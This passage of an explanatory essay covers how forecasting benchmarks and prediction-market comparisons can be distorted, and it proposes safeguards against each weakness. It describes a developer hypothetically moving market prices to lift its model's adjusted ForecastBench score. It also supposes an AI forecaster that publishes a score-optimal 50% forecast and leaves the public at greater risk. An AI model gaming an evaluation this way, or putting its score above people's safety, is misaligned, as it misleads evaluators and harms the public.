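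Stabenow won in 2018. A price of 78% would have had a Brier score of 0.048, while the day's low of 63% would have had 0.137. If a tester had recorded the low, a model that forecast 78% would have appeared to beat the market by almost 0.09, although it had no more information than traders had a day earlier. Averaging prices over several days or several exchanges would reduce this effect.

A developer could, hypothetically, distort a market price to make its model look better. On ForecastBench, a less accurate market price makes a question count as harder, which improves the adjusted score of everyone who answered it. The model would gain on the superforecasters, who answered their questions in 2024, but not on rivals in the same round.

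AI systems now trade in these markets. The founder who reported making $2 million on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had already taken the easy money and that others with similar AIs were competing with him. A benchmark may therefore compare a model's forecasts with a price that the model's own trades have moved. If those trades made the price more accurate, the model would appear less skilled than it is. Developers could disclose their trades so that testers can leave out the affected questions.

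Some forecasters can also influence the event. Manifold's help page, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, suggests that users bet on achieving their own goals while others bet against them as motivation. A person who forecasts a 99% chance of going to the gym today can ensure a good score by going. Astral Codex Ten says that, in rare cases, people threaten journalists to suppress information that would lose them a bet.

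A forecast can also change the outcome simply because people believe it. Sempere and Lawsen use the example of Ebola forecasts, which may affect how governments respond and therefore how many people die. Suppose that publishing a forecast of q leads to precautions that lower the chance of an outbreak to 1 − q. The expected Brier score is then

q² − 2q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 3q² − 3q + 1,

which is best at q = 50%, where it equals 0.25. A forecast of 80% would cut the chance of an outbreak to 20% but would score 0.52. A forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 50% and leave the public at greater risk.

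AI forecasters could face the same conflict if governments began to act on their forecasts. Testers can avoid it by keeping forecasts sealed until the questions resolve, but then nobody can use the warnings. Testers can more easily exclude questions that an entrant can settle. Metaculus bars its own employees and members of their households from its competitions because it decides how the questions resolve.
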